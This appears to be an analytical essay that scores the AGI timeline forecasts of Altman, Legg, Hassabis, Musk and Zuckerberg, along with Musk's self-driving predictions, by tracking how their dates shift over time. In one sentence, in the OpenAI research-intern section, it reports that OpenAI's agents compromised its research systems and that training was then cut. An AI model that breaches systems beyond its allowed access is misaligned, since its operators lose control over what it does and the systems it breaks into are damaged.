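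Brockman was more consistent. That spring, in an interview published by Kantrowitz as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that text models were "going to go to AGI" and that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". In June, Altman still expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, while the heads of rival companies expected it sooner, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

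Two months later, Altman gave his earliest date for AGI. In *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME report published a week before the launch of Astra, he said OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company was "80% of the way" there.

The forecast date for AGI moved only three months earlier in 19 months, a slope of about −0.15, if we follow Armstrong and Sotala's rule and use the midpoint of each range. The January 2025 forecast covered a presidential term, so its midpoint was January 2027. The midpoint of the August 2026 forecast is late October 2026. The deadline moved much more, from January 2029 to December 2026, which is 25 months earlier and a slope of about −1.3. But a speaker who thinks an event could happen at any time in the next four years, and who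 sees good progress, should name earlier deadlines as the period runs out.

Altman also had new evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that a TIME reporter watched sixteen AI agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem in a demonstration of Astra, and that Altman believed the model's ability to produce new knowledge would bring OpenAI closer to AGI. But he had spent two years saying that AGI would matter less than people thought and that the term wasn't useful, so some of the change probably came from a lower standard for AGI. Chen's 80% has a similar problem, because nobody knows whether the remaining 20% will be harder than the rest.

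The forecast is almost impossible to check because Altman would decide what counts and OpenAI need not release the system. On December 1, 2026, with a month to go, he told an audience of Amazon's cloud customers that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He also predicted that progress, which had sped up sharply in 2026, would speed up again in 2027. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports these claims at length but no declaration of AGI.

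The day before, he and Brockman had called for limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he has more reservations about the next four years than before. The two days' messages are consistent, since limiting superintelligence only makes sense if one expects to be able to build it. His forecasts of capability were as high as ever, but he was now much more worried about them. He had shown signs of this worry in September, when he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

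Altman and Brockman also proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on it over time. This would help anyone who tracks their claims, because perplexity is a number, unlike "AGI", and forecasts of it on a fixed set of texts would be easy to check. However, a better perplexity score doesn't show that a model can do a job or make a discovery.

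### Agents, the research intern and "very small discoveries"

Four of OpenAI's claims gave dates that have now passed. The oldest is Altman's 2019 prediction that by 2025 AGI would "feel within reach to many people in the industry". Project Flux rightly graded it correct, though Altman's own statements helped make people feel that way.

Altman's prediction about agents in *Reflections* was more useful. He wrote that they "may" start doing jobs in 2025 and noticeably affect what companies produce. This claim has no official judge, and the word "may" meant he couldn't be strictly wrong. Read generously, it came true in software, since Claude was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025. But as most people would read it, it did not come true, because agents had changed very little by the end of the year, even at OpenAI.

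OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of the company's research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used them every day, in amounts that would cost more than $600 a day at customer prices. If the test is daily use by a typical OpenAI researcher, Altman's claim came true between 12 and 19 months after he made it. That gives a stretch factor between 1 and 1.6, which is better than Amodei's for code. Most companies were presumably slower, since OpenAI's researchers get its models first. Daily use also doesn't prove that output changed. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal.

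The goal of an automated research intern had a firmer date. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reports that in October 2025 Altman expected an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026. In August 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the still unreleased Astra was that intern, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", which makes the stretch factor about 1.

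Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published its own assessment. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the published evidence shows how heavily people use agents. In mid-August, for example, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

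OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose for both easier and harder tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But it suggests that the system is far from working alone for days. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of getting through each six-hour stretch of a task without help, it would complete a task of three eight-hour days, which has four such stretches, unaided about 6% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a single early correction might be enough for the whole task. OpenAI met its goal as it defined it, but an outsider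 who read "intern-level research assistant" in October 2025 could fairly have expected something more independent.

Companies also have more control over whether they meet their own goals than over whether a forecast about the whole economy comes true. OpenAI chose a standard it thought it could reach and had eleven months to reach it, so meeting it on time is weak evidence of how well Altman predicts AGI. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much harder. It may also become harder to score, because Pachocki has said he hopes the industry will slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI cut its training sharply in July 2026 after its agents compromised its research systems. Later restrictions had less effect on the total. In the week after August 7, when OpenAI tightened security around Astra, the computing power it gave to Astra-class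 models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If the automated researcher is late, OpenAI will be able to blame safety pauses, and the amount of work that moved to other models will help to show whether that is fair.

The forecast about discoveries erred in the other direction. In autumn 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected AI in 2026 to be "capable of making very small discoveries" and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". If even some of the major mathematical results that OpenAI announced in 2026 hold up, significant discoveries arrived within about a year, while OpenAI had been confident of them only after two, and the stretch factor would be about 0.5. OpenAI never ruled out bigger discoveries before 2028, so its forecast was too cautious rather than false. At Amazon's event Altman said that at the start of 2026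 few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics or discover new knowledge. OpenAI's own published forecast had been just as modest.

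## Google DeepMind's nearly fixed dates

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, had predicted when human-level AI would arrive before the company started in 2010. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported his prediction in December 2009 as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance that the true date would fall between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview cited by TIME, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. On the last day of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mean was 2028 and its mode, the most likely year, was 2025.

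Legg says he formed the idea even earlier, in 2001. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, he read a book by Ray Kurzweil that year and came to believe that computing power and data would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He thought this growth would give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could exploit it. The 2001 date relies on his memory, but his recorded forecasts since 2009 have been unusually consistent. He repeated the 50% estimate to Patel in October 2023, and again in December 2025. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

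### What it took to keep 2028

A forecaster needs encouraging evidence to keep the same date for fifteen years, because each year without AGI rules out some of the forecast's early dates. Legg's three figures from the 2011 interview allow a rough estimate of this effect. They fit a log-normal curve with a median of 17 years, which gives a 42.6% chance of AGI by 2026. AGI hadn't arrived (Legg said in September that declaring it was premature), so 57.4% of the probability remains. The two years up to 2028 account for 7.4 points of that, or 13%. Someone who had made Legg's forecast in 2011 and learned nothing else since should therefore have cut the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 13%. The narrower curve on his blog gives 24%, and a constant yearly chance gives 8%.

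Raising the probability from 13% back to 50% requires multiplying the odds by almost seven, so the progress people saw between 2011 and 2026 must be about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it comes later. Starting from 24%, the factor is only about three. The changes over that period could easily justify either factor. In February 2022 Legg recalled on the company's podcast, *DeepMind*, that ten or twelve years earlier the notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. By 2026 AI could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours.

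Legg's intermediate predictions came true late. In 2009 he expected computers that perform 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test did so in 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't hear. Gato took about 1.3 times as long to arrive as he had expected for the proto-AGI. Applied to the 17 years between 2011 and 2028, the same ratio would have moved his date for AGI to 2033. Most of the evidence that justifies 2028 must therefore have come after 2022.

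He had also said that one sign of human-level AI being near would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from sight and sound, and carry its understanding from one game to another. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this, although those games are visually far simpler than real video.

So the news was probably good enough, but it is still odd that the figure never moved. Good news would have had to offset the passing of time almost exactly, year after year, to keep it at 50%. The probability must end at either 0 or 100%, and for a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, the squares of all the revisions should add up to 0.25 on average. Legg's publicly stated revisions added up to zero until September 2026, despite the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. He may have foreseen these advances better than most people did,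 or he may have been rounding to an old and memorable number.

Legg may instead have changed what he was forecasting. In The Decoder's December 2025 article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, the 50% applies to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. If "human-level" meant minimal AGI in 2011, his date has a slope of 0. If it meant full AGI, the date slipped from 2028 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034 over 14 years, for a slope of 0.2 to 0.4. In 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term and said a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, so it is unclear from those remarks which kind he meant.

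### Legg's first revision

Legg finally changed his forecast on November 25, 2026, when, according to Inc. Russia, he raised the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. This multiplies the odds by 1.9. The square of the 0.15 change in probability is 0.0225, or 9% of the sum of squared changes expected between the first forecast and the outcome.

Legg's revision came at the end of ten days of announcements about AI-assisted results in math and physics, which VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes. On November 20, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude over about six weeks, and proof-checking software accepted it. On the day Legg revised his forecast, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team posted a proposed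 quantum theory of gravity that he had worked out with Astra. Other physicists dispute the theory.

Legg raised his estimate by 15 points within ten weeks of calling himself comfortable with 50%, which looks like a response to events. The increase is hard to attribute to salesmanship, because the most striking results came from Google's rivals. Those results are also odd evidence for minimal AGI, since most people don't prove famous conjectures, and a model that does could still fail at ordinary tasks that require it to remember last week. Legg may also have been reacting to Gemini Neon, which Google released that month, and to results he had presumably seen inside the company. If outside forecasters raised their own figures by a similar amount over the same weeks, public news would be enough to explain his revision.

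The new forecast will be easy to score once someone settles what "by 2028" means. In December 2025 The Decoder reported that he expected minimal AGI in roughly two years, which points to the start of 2028. Many people would allow him until the end of that year. At the end of November 2026, the earlier deadline was 13 months away and the later one was 25 months away.

### Hassabis, from 2030 to 2029

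Demis Hassabis has kept his strict definition of AGI, so a change in his predicted date should mean that he has changed his mind about when it will arrive. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a test he proposes for AGI, in which an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 would have to arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer recalled that Hassabis had given AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade when he spoke in Paris the year before. Hassabis answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives a much vaguer range from December 2025. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports his statements of April and June 2026 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).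 His latest forecast is in an October 2026 magazine profile, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, in which he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

| Date | What he said | Target date for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | "probably a handful of years away" | Too vague |
| February 2025, Paris | 50% by the end of the decade | December 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | June 2033 |
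| January 2026, Davos | "same kind of timeline" as in Paris | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | No central date |
| May 2026, after Google I/O | About 2030, with 2029 possible | June 2030 |
| June 2026, Stanford | 3 to 5 years, give or take a year | June 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | April 2029 |

The six usable statements give a slope of −1.1, which means his date moved about 13 months earlier for each year that passed. But the slope depends heavily on which statements one includes and whether the decade ends in December 2030 or December 2029.

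| Statements included | Slope if the decade ends in 2030 | Slope if it ends in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Without December 2025 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Without December 2025 and October 2026 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only those up to January 2026 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Only those from December 2025 on | −3.9 | −3.3 |

This table could support the claim that Hassabis's forecast date was rolling, fixed or quickly getting earlier. Much of this ambiguity comes from the range he gave in December 2025. Its midpoint is two and a half years later than the date he had given in Paris, yet a month after giving the range he said that his timeline was about the same. He was probably using a familiar round phrase in December. If the range is excluded, his date stayed close to 2030 from February 2025 to June 2026, and then moved about 14 months earlier in four months.

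Hassabis had reasons for that last move. At Davos in January, he thought one or two ingredients might still be missing, such as the ability to come up with a good question or theory. He also said that AI improving itself without a human in the loop could speed things up, but that it remained to be seen whether this was possible. By May he was describing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. On November 30, in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, his successor as head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited this kind of self-improvement with the recent leap in Google's models. If Kavukcuoglu is right, Hassabis's argument from January justifies an earlier date. But outsiders can't check how much of the leap came from self-improvement, and Kavukcuoglu has an interest in promoting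 Google's models.

Hassabis's date is now also earlier than Legg's for a comparable standard. In December 2025, Legg's estimate for full AGI ran from about the end of 2030 to the end of 2033, within the range Hassabis gave that month. Ten months later, Hassabis expected a system with the full range of human abilities in 2028 or 2029, about when Legg had forecast only minimal AGI.

### What Hassabis told Axios

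At I/O, Google's developer conference, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI improves faster than people can follow. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), published the following week, he explained that he wanted more urgency from governments, economists and the public. "This is partly why I use some of the terms I used," he said, calling them "a little bit provocative". Some coverage of the May 2026 forecast suggests that he named an early date to push governments into preparing, but he gave that reason only for his terms, not for the date.

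The remark is about his vocabulary. In the same interview, he attributed his date to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also said that his economist friends weren't taking AGI seriously enough, and that the coming year of AI agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for it. Someone who wants people to hurry also has a motive to name early dates, which may have influenced his forecast, but the interview still gives a good reason to pay more attention to his dates than to his metaphors.

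Reporters added some variation. Axios called 2030 Hassabis's "central estimate" in its newsletter, while Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* said he expected AGI "by 2030". Read literally, the first wording allows an even chance that AGI comes later, and the second makes 2030 the latest date he expects.

### Does Google's money make the difference?

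Google's parent company, Alphabet, is very profitable and can fund its own AI research, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have depended on investors. If the need to raise money makes leaders name early dates, Google's leaders should name later ones and change them less. They did so for a long time. At Davos, Hassabis still gave the end of the decade as his date, while Amodei defended a forecast of 2026 or 2027 in the same session.

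But Google does face financial pressure. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that investors are worried about the return. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, and it had a reason to want people to believe in AI for science. In September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to debate AGI, with the message that AGI is close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

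Google differs from its rivals in other ways that could affect the dates. Hassabis's definition of AGI is stricter than OpenAI's, which by itself would produce a later date. He trained as a neuroscientist and cares most about scientific discovery, where experiments take time. He stopped running the laboratory day to day in August 2026, two months before his most optimistic forecast. A single company isn't enough evidence to show which of these differences affects the dates.

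Legg's record offers a slightly better comparison, because his definition and temperament presumably changed less than his employer's finances did. He named 2028 before DeepMind existed, repeated it while DeepMind was a young start-up, and kept it for more than a decade after Google bought the company in 2014. Nothing in this record suggests that his date depended on who was funding him, but he is only one person, and an unusually stubborn one. A proper test would need forecasts from several leaders, made before and after their companies gained or lost the need for outside money.

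## Elon Musk's rolling forecasts

Elon Musk keeps predicting that AGI is roughly the same number of years away, so his predicted date moves later as time passes. Legg, by contrast, has predicted almost the same date since 2011.

In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that Musk had accelerated his forecast. The new date is earlier than an older prediction of AGI by 2029, which AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* mentions. NDTV quotes another version from 2024, that AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years".

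His dates have moved later since then. In a 2025 remark on Taylor's list, he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, according to Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*. On August 31 he replied on X to another executive's post about AI agents that hack software, writing that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*. Three weeks later, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported a forecast that AI would surpass humans in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

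| Date | Standard | Wording or confidence | Target date | Stated wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | AGI | "could" | By 2029 | Unknown |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | "probably" | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| 2024 | Smarter than the smartest human | "probably next year" | 2025, or within two years | Up to 2 years |
| 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | "may"; "for sure" a year later | End of 2025, or 2026 at the latest | 6–18 months, if said in mid-year |
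| October 2025 | AGI, reached by xAI's model Grok 5 | 10% | None | None |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | "might" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11–23 months |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | "will" | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Better than humans in all fields | Not given | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15–27 months |
| November 2026 | Far better than humans in all fields, with robots | "will" | None | None |

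The 10% for Grok 5 is the only probability in the table, and it is surprisingly low given that Musk had said "for sure" in the same year. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since another model could have got there first. Grok 5 was still unreleased on November 10, 2026, when Musk said it "should exceed" Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that he called Opus 5.5 a "masterpiece" and conceded that his next model would fall short of it. He can evidently be frank about xAI's current models even when he is optimistic about later ones.

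### The slope of his dates

Most of these statements give an earliest and a latest date. There are four statements to compare if the August and September forecasts count as one and the 2025 remark came in mid-year. A perfect rolling forecast, which always stays the same distance away, would have a slope of 1. The earliest dates have a slope of 0.8, meaning they moved almost ten months later for each year that passed. The latest dates have a slope of 1.1, taking "within two years" as the limit for April 2024, and the midpoints have a slope of 0.95.

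Musk has also forecast when AI will exceed all people combined. In April 2024 he said this would happen in five years. In January 2026 he said "2030 or 2031, call it 5 years from now", according to PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk*. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he was still predicting it within five years in July 2026, and Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026) quotes the same figure from an interview with The Economist. Over those 27 months, the target date therefore moved back 27 months, from April 2029 to July 2031, a slope of exactly 1. However, AzerNEWS counts the first five years from the end of 2025, when AI was supposed to overtake individuals. On that reading, the original target was the end of 2030 and the slope is only about 0.2. Musk's wording fits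 the first reading better, but people also tend to repeat round numbers like "five years" without recalculating.

These slopes are the opposite of optimism drift, which would move the dates earlier. Only the jump from 2029 to 2025, before or during April 2024, resembles drift, and even that may partly reflect a different standard. His standard has also changed since then. "Smarter than any human at anything" is a stricter test than "smarter than any one human", which could explain some of the delay. But the forecast of August 2026 covers only digital tasks, which makes the test easier again, and its date was even later.

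News reports can make Musk's timeline seem to be speeding up when it is slipping. PPC Land described his January 2026 forecast as faster than earlier industry forecasts, although the date he predicted was a year later than the one he had given in 2024.

Musk's slipping dates suggest a level bias, but his AI forecasts alone are weak evidence for one. Only the 2024 forecast has clearly expired. AI Forecast Ledger grades it a miss, and Taylor calls it "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. His 2025 "for sure" forecast runs until the end of 2026, but he has in effect abandoned it by naming later dates. The first dates in his forecasts were on average 13 months away. Even if a forecaster were right to see a constant 50% chance of success every 13 months, there would be a 21% chance of no success from April 2024 to September 2026, so bad luck might excuse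 Musk's saying "probably", though not "for sure".

### Self-driving Teslas

Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, and his forecasts of self-driving cars form a much longer series. The predicted dates for most of them have passed. The table lists one forecast of full autonomy for each year from 2014 to 2026.

| Date | What Musk predicted | Target date | Stated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | A car whose owner can sleep until it arrives | 2023 | About 9 years |
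| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | 2 years |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy, before regulators approve it | By June 2018 | Under 2 years |
| May 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 2 years |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving | End of 2019 | 14 months |
| February 2019 | Full self-driving, from car park to destination | End of 2019 | 10 months |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of a car that can drive anywhere | End of 2020 | 6 months |
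| January 2021 | Driving more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | 11 months |
| April 2022 | Driving at least as well as a person | End of 2022 | 9 months |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | 8 months |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 14 months |
| April 2025 | Sleeping in the car in many US cities | End of 2025 | 8 months |
| January 2026 | Autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | 11 months |

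All eleven forecasts from December 2015 to April 2025 missed their dates. From November 2018 on, the stated wait averaged ten months, and the predicted date moved about a year later for each year that passed (a slope of 1.00), which is very close to a pure rolling forecast. The slope understates the slippage because Musk also promised less over time. He expected a general solution to self-driving in 2018, but by 2024 he was talking about only two states.

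Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars resemble his AI forecasts in another way. In October 2014 he expected the technology in 2023. A year later he said it was about three years away, which moved the date up to 2018, and that December he moved it up to 2017. Part of the first change may reflect a narrower claim, since in October 2015 he left out regulators. None of the later forecasts in the table moved the date earlier again. The cautious 2014 forecast has also been the least wrong. Twelve years later, owners still can't sleep in their cars, so the wait is already about 1.3 times as long as he forecast then. The two-year forecast of December 2015 already has a stretch factor of at least 5.5.

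Tesla has delivered some of what Musk promised. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, as he had said it would in January, although an employee rode along to monitor safety. That month a Tesla also drove itself from the factory to a customer's home. By October 2026 the service's cars had driven more than 3.3 million miles unsupervised, and by November it was running without human supervisors in eight cities in Texas and Florida. In September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. But in January 2026 Musk had expected robotaxis in dozens of major cities by the end of the year, and the cars Tesla sells to the public still need an attentive driver. His most accurate forecasts have been of launches that Tesla could schedule itself, a few weeks or months ahead.

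### The defence of ambitious dates

In Patel's *Elon Musk*, an interview from February 2026, Musk said he aims for the most aggressive deadline that he thinks has a 50% chance of success, "which means that it'll be late half the time". His reason is that work expands to fill the time available, so a project given five years, which feels to him like "infinity time", would take five years.

This is a sensible way to run a factory, and his companies have built things that others thought impractical. But it doesn't describe his record on cars, in which he was late every time. Seven of the eleven missed forecasts covered separate periods, each beginning after the previous one had ended. If each had really had a 50% chance when he made it, the probability that all seven would fail is 1 in 128, or 0.8%. He also often claimed more than 50%. In February 2019 he said he was certain, and in January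 2021 he was "highly confident". (He has sometimes been more modest. In July 2023 he said that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and in October 2024 he admitted to being "a little optimistic" about timing.)

The defence also works better for cars than for AI. A deadline can make Tesla's engineers work faster, and a deadline for Grok 5 can do the same at xAI. But a forecast that AI in general will outperform everyone by 2027 depends mostly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose engineers don't work for Musk. Even where a deadline helps a team, an investor or car buyer who hears it can't tell that it was meant as motivation.

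In February 2023, Tesla shareholders sued in a federal court in California, claiming that Musk had committed fraud by misleading them about when Tesla's cars would drive themselves. The judge dismissed the case, *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, in September 2024, agreeing with Tesla that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism common among companies. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the shareholders could sue again. The ruling does not mean that the forecasts were reasonable. If anything, it is a reason not to rely on them. The case was also about cars, so it does not settle how a court would treat Musk's AI forecasts, some of which name a year and a fairly definite standard.

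### Do the cars predict the AI?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk repeats his old predictions with later dates, always in a way that helps his share price, and that reporters rarely check his record. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars against both the 2024 forecast and the one from August 2026, and got no reply. Musk's forecasts about AI and self-driving cars do look similar. In April 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", the same phrase he used for superintelligence six years later.

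A forecast's accuracy depends on the field as well as the speaker's habits, though. AI has often moved faster than forecasters expected, while self-driving cars moved more slowly. METR's results for 2026 came months ahead of Greenblatt's extrapolation, and OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" was too cautious. Someone who habitually predicts early dates will be less wrong in a field that often progresses faster than expected, and could in principle be right.

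The difference in speed comes partly from what counts as success. METR's best-known figure requires success only half the time. A car that completed only half its trips would be useless, and Tesla took years to remove the last rare failures even in a few cities. Musk's strictest AI forecasts set a similarly high bar, because a system that is superhuman at "anything digital" can't have a weak spot. The date therefore depends on whichever skill AI learns last. Marcus's candidates for that skill include not making things up and writing prose worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. He also proposed ten challenges for AI at the end of 2024, and by his count AI had solved none or almost none of them by September 2026. Taylor, who judged the same challenges at the end of 2025, thought AI could perhaps pass the one on reading comprehension. Marcus's count may already be out of date, since he wrote the day before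 OpenAI released Astra and two months before the mathematical proofs of November.

Correcting Musk's forecasts for past delays gives very different dates depending on which track record is used. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human within 21 months. By his own later statements, it still wasn't after 32, so the stretch factor is at least 1.5. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital within 16 months. Applying the same factor would move that date to around September 2028, while the factor of 5.5 from his car forecasts would move it to January 2034. Both dates are minimums, since neither of the older predictions has come true yet. The car factor is probably too high for AI, because a model that works on a computer doesn't need new vehicles or approval from regulators in every state, but the AI factor rests on a single forecast.

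Musk's forecasts about cars are a closer precedent for his predictions about other machines in the physical world. He has predicted about a billion humanoid robots by 2036. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called Musk's robot forecasts a "hallucination" and told Marcus that no humanoid robot now in use comes anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity. Musk also told Patel in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and probably closer to 30 (between August 2028 and February 2029). Within five years, he expected to be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing into orbit annually. Patel calculated that even 100 gigawatts a year would take about 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or more than one an hour. Musk replied that airlines operate more flights than that.

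## Claims that became more cautious: Meta's agents and forecasts of job losses

Mark Zuckerberg made bold public forecasts about AI in 2025. By July 2026 he was privately admitting to Meta's employees that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, had improved more slowly than he expected. Musk, by contrast, usually names a new date when an old one passes.

### What Zuckerberg told the public and his staff

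In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The wording is vague, but the claim probably proved wrong. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company sells coding models and who has no reason to understate them, still thought that a model able to do most of a software engineer's job might be six to 12 months away.

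Zuckerberg also guessed in 2025 that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI projects within 12 to 18 months. "And I don't mean autocomplete," he added, in a remark that Taylor lists under 2026. This forecast was more modest than Amodei's about 90% of code, since it required only a majority and allowed more than three times as long. Depending on the month he spoke, the period ends between mid-2026 and mid-2027. Then, in July 2025, he wrote in a public letter that "superintelligence is now in sight", but he gave no date by which the claim could be tested.

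Zuckerberg was much more cautious at an internal meeting on July 2, 2026. He said that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a recording heard by Reuters, whose account appears in The Straits Times as *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). In May, Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. Executives had begun planning the new structure in January and February, when they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and feared that Meta would adapt too slowly. Zuckerberg conceded that they had misjudged the timing and that their bets on the new structure had not yet succeeded.

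This change looks like a response to events. If Zuckerberg remembers correctly, new coding tools made Meta's leaders more optimistic at the start of the year, and some of that optimism had gone by July. They reorganised the company in between. But he was speaking to people who had just lost colleagues, and the reorganisation was easier to excuse if everyone had shared the optimism.

Coding agents improved quickly in the first half of 2026, by METR's measure and Anthropic's own success rates. Zuckerberg could still be right, because he complained about a lack of acceleration, and agents can improve quickly without accelerating. He may also have meant that the agents weren't yet saving Meta much work. He expected more significant benefits in another three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027.

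He made his three optimistic claims publicly, but the cautious one leaked. Anyone who collected only his public statements would have missed the revision. Leaders of other companies may have made similar admissions that nobody recorded.

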